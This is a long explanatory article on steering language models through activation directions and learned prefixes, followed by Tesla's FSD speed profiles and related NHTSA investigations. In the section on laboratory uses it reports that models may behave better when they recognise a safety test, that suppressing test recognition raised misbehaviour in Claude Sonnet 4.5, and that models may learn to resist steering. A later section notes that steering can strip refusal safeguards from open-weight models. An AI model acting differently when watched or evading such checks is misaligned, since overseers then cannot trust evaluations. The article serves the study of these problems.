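| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

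Prompting was the best method overall. The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one but was no easier to steer with the difference between averages, so the gap between the two methods widened from 0.47 to 0.83. If this pattern held for still larger models, the gap would widen further.

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, also adds a single direction, but that direction is trained to produce the desired text. It scored more than twice as high as the difference between averages. The limits of h + αv therefore don't fully explain the weak results for simple steering. A direction that separates two sets of texts well isn't necessarily the best one for changing what the model writes.

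The difference between averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues also found that increasing the steering strength made the models worse at following instructions, so steering itself accounts for part of the low steering score.

The low ranking of sparse autoencoders is disputed. *AXBENCH* found that even simple baselines outperform them, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The second paper uses the same kind of ratings on Gemma 2 9B, with texts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

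*Mind the Coherence Gap*, an informal test on the Alignment Forum, also favoured prompting. It compared prompting with an automatic steering tool from Goodfire, a company that studies how language models work internally. The test covered ten steering goals with 30 prompts each, on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Steering alone reduced coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the requested behaviour than a plain instruction. Steering combined with a prompt did better than steering alone.

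These comparisons mostly concern requests that a model can and will follow. Prompting may not work well for suppressing a behaviour that persists despite instructions, and researchers can't use it to find out what a model would do if it failed to recognise that it was being tested.

### Five hundred concepts in *Science*

A study published in *Science* in February 2026 makes a stronger case for steering. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Boix-Adserà looked for 512 concepts in language models with public weights, including Llama and DeepSeek. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* lists the five classes of concept as fears, experts, moods, favourite places and personas. The concepts include a fear of buttons and the persona of the mathematician Ada Lovelace.

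For a given concept, the researchers might collect 100 prompts that contain it and 100 that don't. They then train a small predictor f to tell the two sets of activations apart. An earlier version of the study, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, gives the details. The program calculates how the prediction responds to small changes in the activations, and averages the result over the examples:

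M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

∇f(h) is the list of slopes of f, one for each number in h. The steering vector is the leading eigenvector of M, the direction that affects the prediction most strongly. The researchers find one vector for each layer and add all of them when running the model. They can also combine two concepts by adding their vectors, for example to get dishonest answers in Shakespearean English.

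According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and applying a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor, with fewer than 500 examples. Steering also improved results on some tasks, such as translating programs from Python to C++. The researchers couldn't test closed models such as Claude.

The same directions are also good at detecting invented answers. On one collection of correct and invented answers, the earlier version of the study reports 93.8% accuracy for a detector using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o when asked to judge the text. Ordinary logistic regression on the same activations reached 93.5%, so nearly all of the advantage came from access to the activations, not the new algorithm. On a second collection, the detector scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%,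 a difference well within the error margins.

How many of the 512 concepts can be steered depends heavily on details of the method. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, a separate paper from the same month, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) at MIT call existing methods "remarkably brittle". With the token choice from the *Science* study, they could steer only 49.3% of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas the news accounts give the impression that all 512 could be steered.

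The problem lies in which token supplies the activations. Every prompt ends with a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, including a marker before the word "assistant" and another after it. The *Science* study used the marker after the word. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried the alternatives, and also a method that picks, for each layer, the token with the most attention to the part of the prompt that introduces the concept. Attention is the model's measure of how much one token draws on another. The table gives the share of concepts steered successfully.

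| Class | Marker before | Marker after | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

Moving the measurement by two tokens raised the success rate for fears from about 10% to 75%, but lowered it for moods. Also changing how the predictor is trained and which layers the program adjusts brought the rate to about 95%.

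If an auditor can't steer a model with a direction linked to deception, the model may still represent deception, and the auditor may only have measured the direction at the wrong token. The auditor can't try every option, because choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³², or about 18 billion billion, combinations.

The *Science* study also reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer, which *AXBENCH* didn't find for its two sizes of Gemma. The two projects used different models, concepts, methods and scoring, so neither result settles how steering will work on the largest models.

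### The same push on different prompts

An average success rate can hide prompts on which the vector does nothing or too much. In the politeness example, suppose the tone changes once the first number in the activation passes 3. A prompt that starts at 2 needs a strength just above 0.33, while one that starts at −4, perhaps because the user is shouting, needs a strength above 2.33. At that strength the first prompt's activation reaches 9, well above the 3 and 5 of the polite texts, so no single α suits both prompts. UC San Diego lists adapting the method to specific inputs among the next steps for the *Science* team.

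Steering can also override what the user asks for. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, found directions for programming languages and libraries, such as one favoring PyTorch over TensorFlow (both are used to build neural networks). In three models, adding these directions greatly increased use of the target language or library when the prompt left the choice open. They often still had an effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. This persistence is a fault in a coding assistant, but it could be an advantage in a safety control because users can't easily override it with a prompt.

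Some side effects have no obvious connection to the goal. A direction that reduces invented facts can also shift the political views a model expresses, or make it more likely to flatter. A developer who tests only for invented facts would miss either change. Because no reward formula specifies which behaviour a steering vector should affect, its tests have to cover behaviours that nobody intended to change.

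The operator can easily sweep α because it is one number, and 20 values would cover the useful range quite finely. Choosing test prompts is harder. A maze game can generate test levels that resemble those the agent will meet, but people can type anything into a language model, and a strength that is moderate for one question may be excessive for another. The results also apply only to the vector, layer and model tested. If the developer fine-tunes the model, the old direction may work less well, and its admissible range needs retesting.

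### Models trained to read scores

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training the model with the adjustable numbers as input. NVIDIA's SteerLM, from 2023, used scores for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. A separate model first scored a large collection of example answers. The language model then learned to write each answer from the question and the answer's scores, so a user could later ask for high helpfulness and low humour. The Constrained Decision Transformer used the same idea, learning to produce actions from a requested reward and cost.

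The scores have a defined meaning because the model saw many answers with each of them. Like the transformer, the method is weak when a user requests a combination of scores that rarely occurs in the examples. In 2024 NVIDIA published a second version that trained the model more directly to match the requested scores.

A simpler version, now in wide use, puts the setting in the prompt as a word instead of adding a number to the activations. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, released in 2025 with public weights, to respond to a reasoning level of low, medium or high given at the start of the conversation. A higher level makes the models produce longer reasoning before they answer. The word has this effect because OpenAI trained the models on it.

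The company Guide Labs builds understandable concepts into its language models during training, so nobody has to search for directions afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes the training method. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, the company strengthens, suppresses and combines concepts in its model Steerling-8B without changing the prompt. In its examples, the same neutral opening leads to text on five different subjects. These are the company's own demonstrations, on a model without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so they don't show how well the concepts would control an assistant's behavior.

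### What laboratories do with steering vectors

The best-known public use was Golden Gate Claude, a partly humorous demonstration that Anthropic ran for 24 hours in May 2024. This version of Claude Sonnet brought every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge or claimed to be the bridge. *Eiffel Tower Llama* (dlouapre) explains that Anthropic's researchers had raised the activity of a feature found with a sparse autoencoder, without changing the prompt. The demonstration showed that a developer could run a steered model for the general public, but this model was unsuitable for ordinary work.

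Developers also steer models in tests before release. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. To measure this effect, Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal representations connected with recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, according to its 2025 system card, a safety report published with the model. The steered version is used only for testing and is never released to users. The result is still hard to interpret, because steering strong enough to stop the model from recognising a test may also disturb its judgement in other ways.

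A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, warns against depending on such tests. It quotes evaluators who concluded that a model's awareness of being evaluated at least partly caused its results, which is why they would want to remove that awareness. But Llama 3.3 70B, a model from December 2024, can already sometimes recover after researchers steer it. If stronger models learn to notice and correct the steering, suppressing a representation may stop having the intended effect. The post is one person's opinion, and its author asks for better experiments on larger models.

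There is no well-known case of a major developer documenting a steering vector as part of a regular product. Goodfire's tool let customers steer models, and Guide Labs offers a model designed to be steered, but neither is evidence that steering controls a widely used assistant. A company could also use steering without announcing it. Developers may avoid steering because a written instruction is easier to change and read, and is more effective in most tests.

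### Safeguards when the weights are public

Some of the concepts researchers can steer are safeguards, such as a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. A direction that strengthens a safeguard can also weaken it. The *Science* team demonstrated both kinds of use and cautioned against the harmful ones.

As with the mood vector, adding a direction to the activations requires write access. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer decides who has that access, and users only send and receive text.

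Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and alter its activations, and the developer can't log or limit that use. The developer also can't withdraw the copies, so it has to judge before publishing whether the model would be acceptable without its safeguards. Good behaviour in tests of the unmodified model doesn't show this. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data gives more lasting protection than training the model to refuse, because steering can bring out only what the model has learned.

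## Learned prefixes: a proof of what a fixed attention layer will not change

Researchers usually find a steering vector by comparing activations, then learn what it does by experiment. Another way to control a frozen language model is prefix-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors placed in front of the text. A proof shows what these vectors can't change inside a layer. It helps explain why prefixes are good at bringing out skills a model already has, but it doesn't rule out a prefix teaching a new one.

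### Training the prefix instead of the model

Li and Liang (2021) introduced the method in *Prefix-Tuning*, using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn tables of data into sentences. They put a prefix, ten positions long by default, before every text. At those positions, each layer receives trained numbers instead of numbers computed from a word, and training changes nothing else. For each new task, the developer stores about 250,000 numbers, roughly 0.1% of the model's size.

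On tasks involving tables, the prefixes did about as well as fine-tuning, and better when there were few training examples. They did slightly worse at summarising news articles with a different model. A larger prefix scored 36.05 on a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 37.25 for fine-tuning.

A prefix is a long conditioning vector whose numbers have no names, like the tuned embeddings in Minecraft. It is more flexible than a written prompt placed before the text. Such a prompt produces numbers at every layer, which a developer could copy into a prefix, so a prefix can do anything the prompt can. A soft prompt, which has trained vectors only at the first layer, falls between the two in flexibility. Any limit on prefixes therefore also applies to soft prompts and written prompts.

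### Attention as a weighted average

These language models are transformers, and each layer has two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, and then a small network processes the result for each token separately.

To update a token, attention gives each token in the text so far a score s. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(s)

Each token also has a value v, which is a list of numbers. The output is the average of the values, using those weights:

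t = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Suppose the text has two words, and the exponentials of their scores are 3 and 1. Their weights are then 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 8 and 4, the output is 7.

### Why the ratios stay the same

Now add a prefix of one vector, with score s₀ and value v₀. The layer calculates the words' scores from the same inputs and the same frozen weights as before, so those scores don't change. The only difference is an extra term in the sum:

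b₀ = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Σ exp(s))

bⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₀) + Σ exp(s)) = (1 − b₀)·aⱼ

Here b₀ is the weight on the prefix and bⱼ is the new weight on word j. Every word's weight is multiplied by the same factor, 1 − b₀. If exp(s₀) is 1, the sum rises from 4 to 5 and the prefix takes a weight of 0.2. The two words now have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, which is still a ratio of three to one, and no prefix can make the second word outweigh the first.

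The new output follows directly:

t′ = b₀v₀ + (1 − b₀)·t

With a prefix value of 2, the output is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6. The prefix moves the output towards v₀, which is the same for every text, and the text affects only how strongly it does so.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper from Oxford, Petrov, Torr and Bibi used this derivation to study what prefixes can't do. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described a prefix as a gated change to the attention output, but didn't examine the limits that follow from this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi also checked the first layer of Meta's LLaMA and found that a prefix left the ratios of attention between the words unchanged. Fine-tuning can change these ratios, for example by turning 3 and 1 into 1 and 3, because it changes the weights that produce the scores.

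*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates this rule, which also holds for longer prefixes. With ten prefix vectors whose exponentials are all 1, the sum is 14 and the two words' weights are 0.21 and 0.07. The prefix gets the other 71% of the weight, so a long prefix can leave the text with little influence on the output. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) moves the prefix out of the attention calculation to avoid this trade-off between prefix and text.

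Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix vectors in nearly the same way whatever the text was, even though having several vectors should allow a more varied effect, because attention could favor different vectors for different texts.

Most layers run several attention calculations, called heads, and add up their outputs. The proof applies to each head separately. A prefix that takes 90% of the attention in one head and 10% in another changes how much each head contributes to the total, even though the ratios within each head stay the same.

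### What prefixes could and could not bring out

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple number tasks, then tried to use a prefix to make the models behave in new ways. The table gives the share of answers that were entirely correct.

| New task | What the model had learned | Trained prefix | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort from high to low | Sorting from low to high | 0% | 85% |
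| Do one chosen task out of four | All four tasks, mixed at random | 90% to 98% | High (no figure given) |
| Sort from low to high, then add 1 | Both steps, as separate tasks | 93% | Not reported |
| Replace each number with how often it occurs | The same four tasks | 0% to 1% | 92% |

In the first test, the model had one layer with one head and had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first. Fine-tuning reversed that order, but the prefix couldn't. While the prefix was in place, accuracy at sorting from low to high also fell from 91% to 0%.

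The second model had learned to sort in either direction and to add 1 or 2 to every number. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector was enough to select any of the four. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention heads work on all four answers at once and the small network after them selects one, so a constant shift from the prefix is enough to change which one it selects. As evidence, they found that the activations formed a separate cluster for each prefix.

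The third result shows that a prefix can get the model to do a task it has never done, if it knows how to do the parts. The fourth task is to replace each number with the number of times it appears in the input, so 3, 0, 0, 1 should give 1, 2, 2, 1. None of the four learned tasks involves counting.

The changed weights in that last row came from LoRA, with exactly as many trained numbers as the prefix, so the prefix didn't fail for lack of numbers. The theorem can't be the whole explanation either, because LoRA changed only the small networks between the attention steps and so couldn't reorder attention within a layer any more than the prefix could. LoRA probably did better because it changed how the model processes each token, whereas a prefix only pulls the attention output towards fixed values.

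A score of 0% also means only that training found no working prefix, not that none exists. Li and Liang reported that prefixes are awkward to train and had to generate theirs with an extra network to keep training stable. Petrov and colleagues wrote in their 2023 preprint that these methods "cannot learn novel tasks that require new attention patterns", but changed this to "may not be able to" in the peer-reviewed version. The weaker wording fits the evidence better.

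They suggest that a failed prefix can indicate a missing skill, which would be useful to an auditor. For the reasons above, I would treat a failure as only weak evidence that the skill is missing, but a success as strong evidence that it is present. They also argue that if prompts mostly bring out existing skills, then when a prompt gets dangerous answers from a safety-trained model, the training hid those skills without removing them.

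### What happens in the next layer

The theorem compares a layer with and without a prefix, given the same inputs. Only the first layer is sure to have the same inputs. The next layer receives outputs that the prefix has altered, so its attention scores and the order of its attention weights can change.

Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. Suppose a token in the second layer originally gives two words attention scores of 1 and 0, which become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the prefix takes 0.2 of the attention everywhere in the first layer, the original scores shrink by a factor of 0.8 × 0.8, to 0.64 and 0. Each score also gains 0.16 times a number that measures how well the word matches the prefix's value. If that number is 0 for the first word and 10 for the second, the scores become 0.64 and 1.6, so the second word now gets more weight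 than the first, 0.72 against 0.28.

This effect is still narrower than that of fine-tuning. Each added amount depends on only one word, so a prefix might, for instance, raise the weight of every verb, but it can't directly change how the layer matches a verb to its subject.

Each word the model writes also becomes part of its input, so a prefix that changes the first word of an answer changes the input to every later step.

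### A prefix that works as a lookup table

Petrov set out to prove that prompting has a firm limit. According to his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), he searched for two functions that no single transformer could produce with different prompts. He found no such pair, and then proved nearly the opposite with the same two colleagues.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), a second peer-reviewed paper by the same authors, shows that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere as closely as desired if the prefix is long enough.

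The prefix works as a lookup table. One part of each vector stores a location p on the sphere and another part stores the answer for that location. The head scores an input x against each entry as

s = λ·(x · p)

where λ is a fixed number. On a sphere, x · p is larger the closer the two points are, so the output is an average of the stored answers that favours the nearest ones. Take a circle with an entry at 0° whose answer is 5 and another at 90° whose answer is 1. With λ = 10, an input at 30° gives the first entry a weight of 0.975, and the output is 4.9. With more entries and a larger λ, the table can follow any smooth curve.

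The number of layers the construction needs grows with the length of the text but not with the accuracy required.

The two theorems are compatible because they concern different attention weights. Under the first, a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the words of a text. The second relies on the text's attention to the prefix, which a prefix can control freely. When the words have to interact, the construction uses frozen network weights that the researchers designed for that purpose.

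An ordinary model with a short prefix is very different from this. Nobody designed its weights to look up answers, and a lookup table grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. With ten entries along each dimension, a table needs 1,000 vectors for three dimensions and a million for six. The GPT-2 models that Li and Liang used have at least 1,024 numbers per token in each layer. A prefix of ten vectors can't store such a table, so it has to depend on what the model already does. Hossain and colleagues encountered a similar limit when they blended a new network with a frozen policy.

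### Shorter prompts and random weights

A later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), greatly reduces the number of prompt tokens needed in theory, but only for a transformer with an unusual activation function in its first layer.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, replaced the designed weights with random, untrained ones. They prove that one attention layer with such weights can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones, given the right soft prompt. The number of vectors in the prompt, their size and the width of the network trade off against one another.

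A random network has no skills to bring out, so the prompt supplies everything specific to the task. This matters for safety because freezing the weights doesn't by itself limit what a network can do. Someone who can insert any number of vectors of any size could, in principle, add behaviour that the network never learned in training. An operator who accepts prefixes from outside should therefore cap the number and size of the vectors.

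Written prompts are more restricted, since each token's vector comes from a fixed list. Even so, *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite-size transformer exists that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. As with the lookup table, the proof does not show that any model in use can do this.

Some proofs of the limits of prompting don't apply to real models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that an earlier proof for single-layer transformers assumes that the step producing the attention values loses no information. That assumption fails in BERT-Base, an older model in which each head compresses 768 numbers into 64.

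Petrov leaves open whether a model trained on ordinary text ever becomes a universal approximator. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical account of trained models. It treats a model as a predictor that starts from all its training data and uses the prompt to narrow down which case applies.

Suppose a network has trained on flips of coins whose chance of heads could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the prompt contains 100 flips with 20 heads, an ideal network will put the chance of heads on the next flip at about 21%. The prompt has made it a good predictor for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

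Suppose the operator wants a predictor for a coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The predictor should start undecided between the two values and settle on one after a few flips. No series of flips in the prompt will produce this behavior, because flips can only narrow the estimate around a single value. Genewein and colleagues conclude that this requires changing the weights.

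## Tesla's speed profiles: an adjustable driving style on public roads

Most of the adjustable driving policies described so far have driven only in simulators, but Tesla's customers can already change how their cars drive on public roads. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. The driver also chooses one of five speed profiles, from most cautious to most aggressive: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

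The driver, who supervises the car, chooses a profile from a range that Tesla has fixed. Tesla doesn't seem to have published how the software uses this setting, so the profiles may or may not work through a conditioning vector.

### What the profiles change

The driver switches between profiles with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel. According to *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller EVANNEX, the car sets its speed based on the profile, the posted limit and the surrounding traffic. The profile also affects how often the car overtakes and changes lanes, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

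Tesla's release notes give few details. In the notes for version 14.1.2, from October 2025, Tesla introduced Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry", as quoted in Klender's *Tesla ‘Mad Max’ gets its first bit of regulatory attention*. In the notes for version 15, from November 2026, Tesla promises better speed handling in each profile but gives no speeds.

The available figures come from drivers. In Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*, Klender found that Hurry never went more than 10 mph over the limit, while Standard stayed 4 to 5 mph over. Mad Max kept pace with the surrounding traffic, which sometimes exceeded 80 mph in a 55 mph zone. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* describes a video of a Tesla in Mad Max doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone. The driver who posted it said the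 mode does not go above 85 mph.

Higher speed makes a crash more severe and gives the driver less time to correct a mistake by the software. At 84 mph a car covers about 38 metres per second, compared with 29 at 65 mph, and needs about two-thirds more distance to brake to a stop.

Version 15 also relaxes the cabin camera's checks on the driver's attention in the faster profiles, according to Tesla Mag's *FSD V15*. It isn't clear whether the checks are now looser than in the slower profiles or only looser than before. Either way, the profile affects how strictly the car supervises its driver, and loosening the checks is the wrong change for the profiles that leave the driver the least time to react.

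Before version 14, drivers could set a maximum speed as well as a profile. According to the older manual described by SlashGear, they chose how far above the limit the car could go, as a percentage. Tesla removed this control in version 14, so the profile now determines both speed and style. Drivers can't choose brisk lane changes without also allowing speeding.

The profile names don't have fixed meanings either. 凤凰网 reports that a profile's behaviour can change considerably from one update to the next. Some owners complained that Standard drove too fast, and others that Mad Max drove below the speed limit.

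### A sudden drop from Mad Max to Hurry

Klender also found that switching from Mad Max to Hurry in version 14.2.1 slowed the car abruptly enough to shift his body forward, though he didn't consider it violent. Some of Teslarati's readers had noticed the same thing. This is a reviewer's impression, without measurements, and later versions may behave differently.

At the speeds he reported, a car keeping up with traffic at 82 mph in a 55 mph zone has to lose 17 mph, because Hurry allows only 65. Slowing down over ten seconds would mean a gentle deceleration of 0.8 m/s², but over three seconds it would be 2.5 m/s², which could surprise a driver following closely.

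Klender sometimes switched to a slower profile because the car tried to overtake slower cars on the right in Mad Max. He wanted the car to overtake differently, but the switch also changed its speed by a large amount. Tesla could reduce the problem by limiting how fast the target speed falls after a switch, much like the step limits proposed for Amazon's maze agent.

### How a profile might enter the software

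The driving network could take the profile as an input, as in the reward-conditioned policies that researchers have trained by self-play. Or the profile could change a number in a separate planning program, such as the margin added to the speed limit. Tesla could also use both methods.

Tesla's *Article 39*, its application for European approval, describes a neural network that imitates good human driving. It also describes a "current maximum speed", which a function called vision max speed can raise above the detected limit. FSD therefore seems to keep at least one explicit speed limit alongside what the network has learned, and a speed profile could work by changing that limit.

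Klender's fixed margins of 10 mph and 4 to 5 mph would fit this explanation, but a network trained on examples labelled by profile could learn the same margins. The extra lane changes could also come either from a network that takes the profile as input or from a higher target speed alone, because a faster car catches up with more slower cars.

Tesla's profiles are good evidence of what happens when a company sells adjustable driving behaviour to the public, but not for or against conditioning vectors in particular.

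### The rolling-stop recall

An earlier set of Tesla profiles led to a recall in 2022. In October 2020, Tesla had released a function that let cars roll through junctions where every road has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Tesla later described it in a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold:

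1. The profile settings enabled the function.
2. The car was approaching a junction with stop signs on every road.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. The driver controlled only the first condition, by choosing a profile. The profiles that allowed rolling stops were "Average" and "Assertive", according to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs*.

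Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 cars. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying that "there were no safety issues". Tesla disabled the function through an over-the-air update, sent from early February.

Tesla reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. The recall covered every car whose software offered a profile that allowed rolling stops, though some drivers may never have chosen one. For the purposes of the recall, a dangerous setting was a defect even in cars where nobody was using it.

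The remedy was also unusually simple, because Tesla could switch the behaviour off. Its cars rolled through stop signs under a list of explicit conditions, which looks like a rule that engineers had written. The policies trained for Tartu, by contrast, drove through stop signs because nothing in their reward favoured stopping. A network that had learned to roll through stop signs by imitating people might have no rule to switch off, in which case Tesla would have to retrain it or add an outside rule.

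Stop signs are still one of FSD's weaker points in Tesla's own tests. On fixed routes in six European cities, the safety driver took over in 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests. That is a pass rate of 93%, compared with more than 99% across all tests. Tesla classed none of these failures as safety-critical, and the published results don't show how many were rolling stops.

### Red lights, wrong lanes and Mad Max

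On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million cars, and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that entered a junction on a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

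The agency accepts that the driver is responsible for obeying traffic laws. It is therefore investigating whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't step in.

Mad Max reached customers about nine days after the investigation began. On 24 October, NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for more information about the mode, and added that the driver is "fully responsible" for operating the car and obeying the law (Field, 2025, *NHTSA Seeks Answers From Tesla About 'Mad Max' Mode*). Tesla didn't immediately comment, but it reposted a customer's praise of how fast the mode weaves through traffic (Carrier Management, 2025).

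These questions were not a formal defect investigation of Mad Max, and the formal investigation has paid little attention to the profiles so far. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asks for 33 details about each incident, including the software version, the mileage and whether the car warned the driver, but not the selected profile. NHTSA also asked for the cars' data logs, which may record the profile, but the main table of incidents won't show whether cars in Mad Max run more red lights than cars in Chill.

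Tesla's answers were due by 19 January 2026. NHTSA extended the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February after Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

In April, Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the traffic violations. It also reported that NHTSA had moved a separate FSD investigation, covering about 3.2 million cars, to a more advanced stage in March. Neither the traffic-violation investigation nor the questions about Mad Max appear to have produced a public outcome by late November 2026.

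By then NHTSA was also considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones, as Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The evidence consists of three videos and four listed incidents, with no reported crashes, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers Tesla robotaxi school-zone speeding petition*. About 1,000 vehicles are involved, and NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate. The usual answer that the driver is responsible for the speed doesn't apply to these cars, because the passenger isn't driving.

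Tesla began releasing version 15 to a first group of US customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) confirms that the driver still has to watch the road at all times. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in "critical" interventions, but it hasn't defined "critical" or said what it compared.

### The dispute over a maximum speed

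In August 2026, a Tesla enthusiast wrote on X that he hoped the old maximum-speed control would never return. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, agreed and called the control an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a popular solution that causes more trouble than it saves. He wrote that Tesla was instead working on "better learning of user's implied preferences".

According to EVANNEX, the car learns to drive faster if the driver keeps pressing the accelerator because it is too slow, and to drive more slowly if the driver keeps slowing it down. Musk had said in July that a future version would also learn preferences for lanes and parking.

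This approach is defensible because a single number can't suit every road, and a car that holds 60 mph while everyone else does 75 may be a hazard. The car can also misread the speed limit, and a maximum based on that reading will then be wrong too. Klender's complaint about version 14.2.1 supports Elluswamy here, because Klender disliked the fixed margins and wanted the car to adapt to traffic.

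The critics' main reply is that the owner, not Tesla, still pays the fine when the car breaks the speed limit, as 凤凰网 points out. Many owners would like to set the speed themselves and have the profile control only the driving style. Some say they often take over from FSD because it drives at the wrong speed, and Tesla wants to reduce such takeovers.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A profile or a learned preference influences which speed the car chooses. A maximum speed limits the result, whatever the car would otherwise choose:

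actual speed = min(chosen speed, maximum speed)

Klender reported that in a 55 mph zone, the car drives at 65 mph in Hurry and might follow the traffic at 80 in Mad Max. With a maximum of 60, it would drive at 60 in either profile, even if an update made Hurry faster or the car had learned that its owner likes to speed. The driver could rely on that maximum without knowing anything about the network.

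The maximum is reliable only if a program outside the network enforces it. If Tesla only gave the number to the network as another input, the network could still exceed it, as with the thrust limit in the racing drone. It's unclear how strictly Tesla enforced the old control.

Even an enforced maximum speed would solve only part of the problem. A maximum of 75 mph doesn't stop a car from driving at 50 mph past a school, and no speed limit controls how closely the car cuts in after overtaking. A maximum set as a margin above the posted limit adapts better to different roads, but it works only if the car reads the limit correctly.

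Tesla could let the car learn its owner's preferences and also let the owner set a maximum speed. Elluswamy doesn't explain in his short post why this would be worse than learned preferences alone. A driver who sets the maximum too low for the traffic might cause a hazard, but the same driver can already choose the Sloth profile.

Learned preferences also make it harder to know which setting is in use. A driver can read "Standard" on the screen, but a preference built up from hundreds of presses on the accelerator has no obvious name. The car may also infer the wrong preference, since someone who speeds up for a week because of a medical emergency doesn't necessarily want it to drive faster afterwards.

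Version 15 includes a preference that the driver can inspect. The car slows down when it detects a speed camera, and the driver can cancel this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the car stops slowing down at a camera after the driver cancels twice there. The driver can restore the original behaviour by deleting the saved location.

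### New settings under US recall rules

US carmakers don't need NHTSA's approval before they release driver assistance software. The agency can investigate afterwards and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect. So Tesla could introduce Mad Max during an open investigation, and NHTSA asked about it after customers were using it.

Under this regulatory system, it makes little difference whether a new setting changes the network's weights. The 2022 recall dealt with what the car could do at a junction. NHTSA's December 2025 letter defines the system under investigation as all versions of FSD, including the software and data that affect how it performs. The agency asks Tesla to describe every change to FSD's design, software or function that may relate to the violations, including changes planned for the next 120 days. For each change, Tesla must say whether it will file a recall and, if not,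 why.

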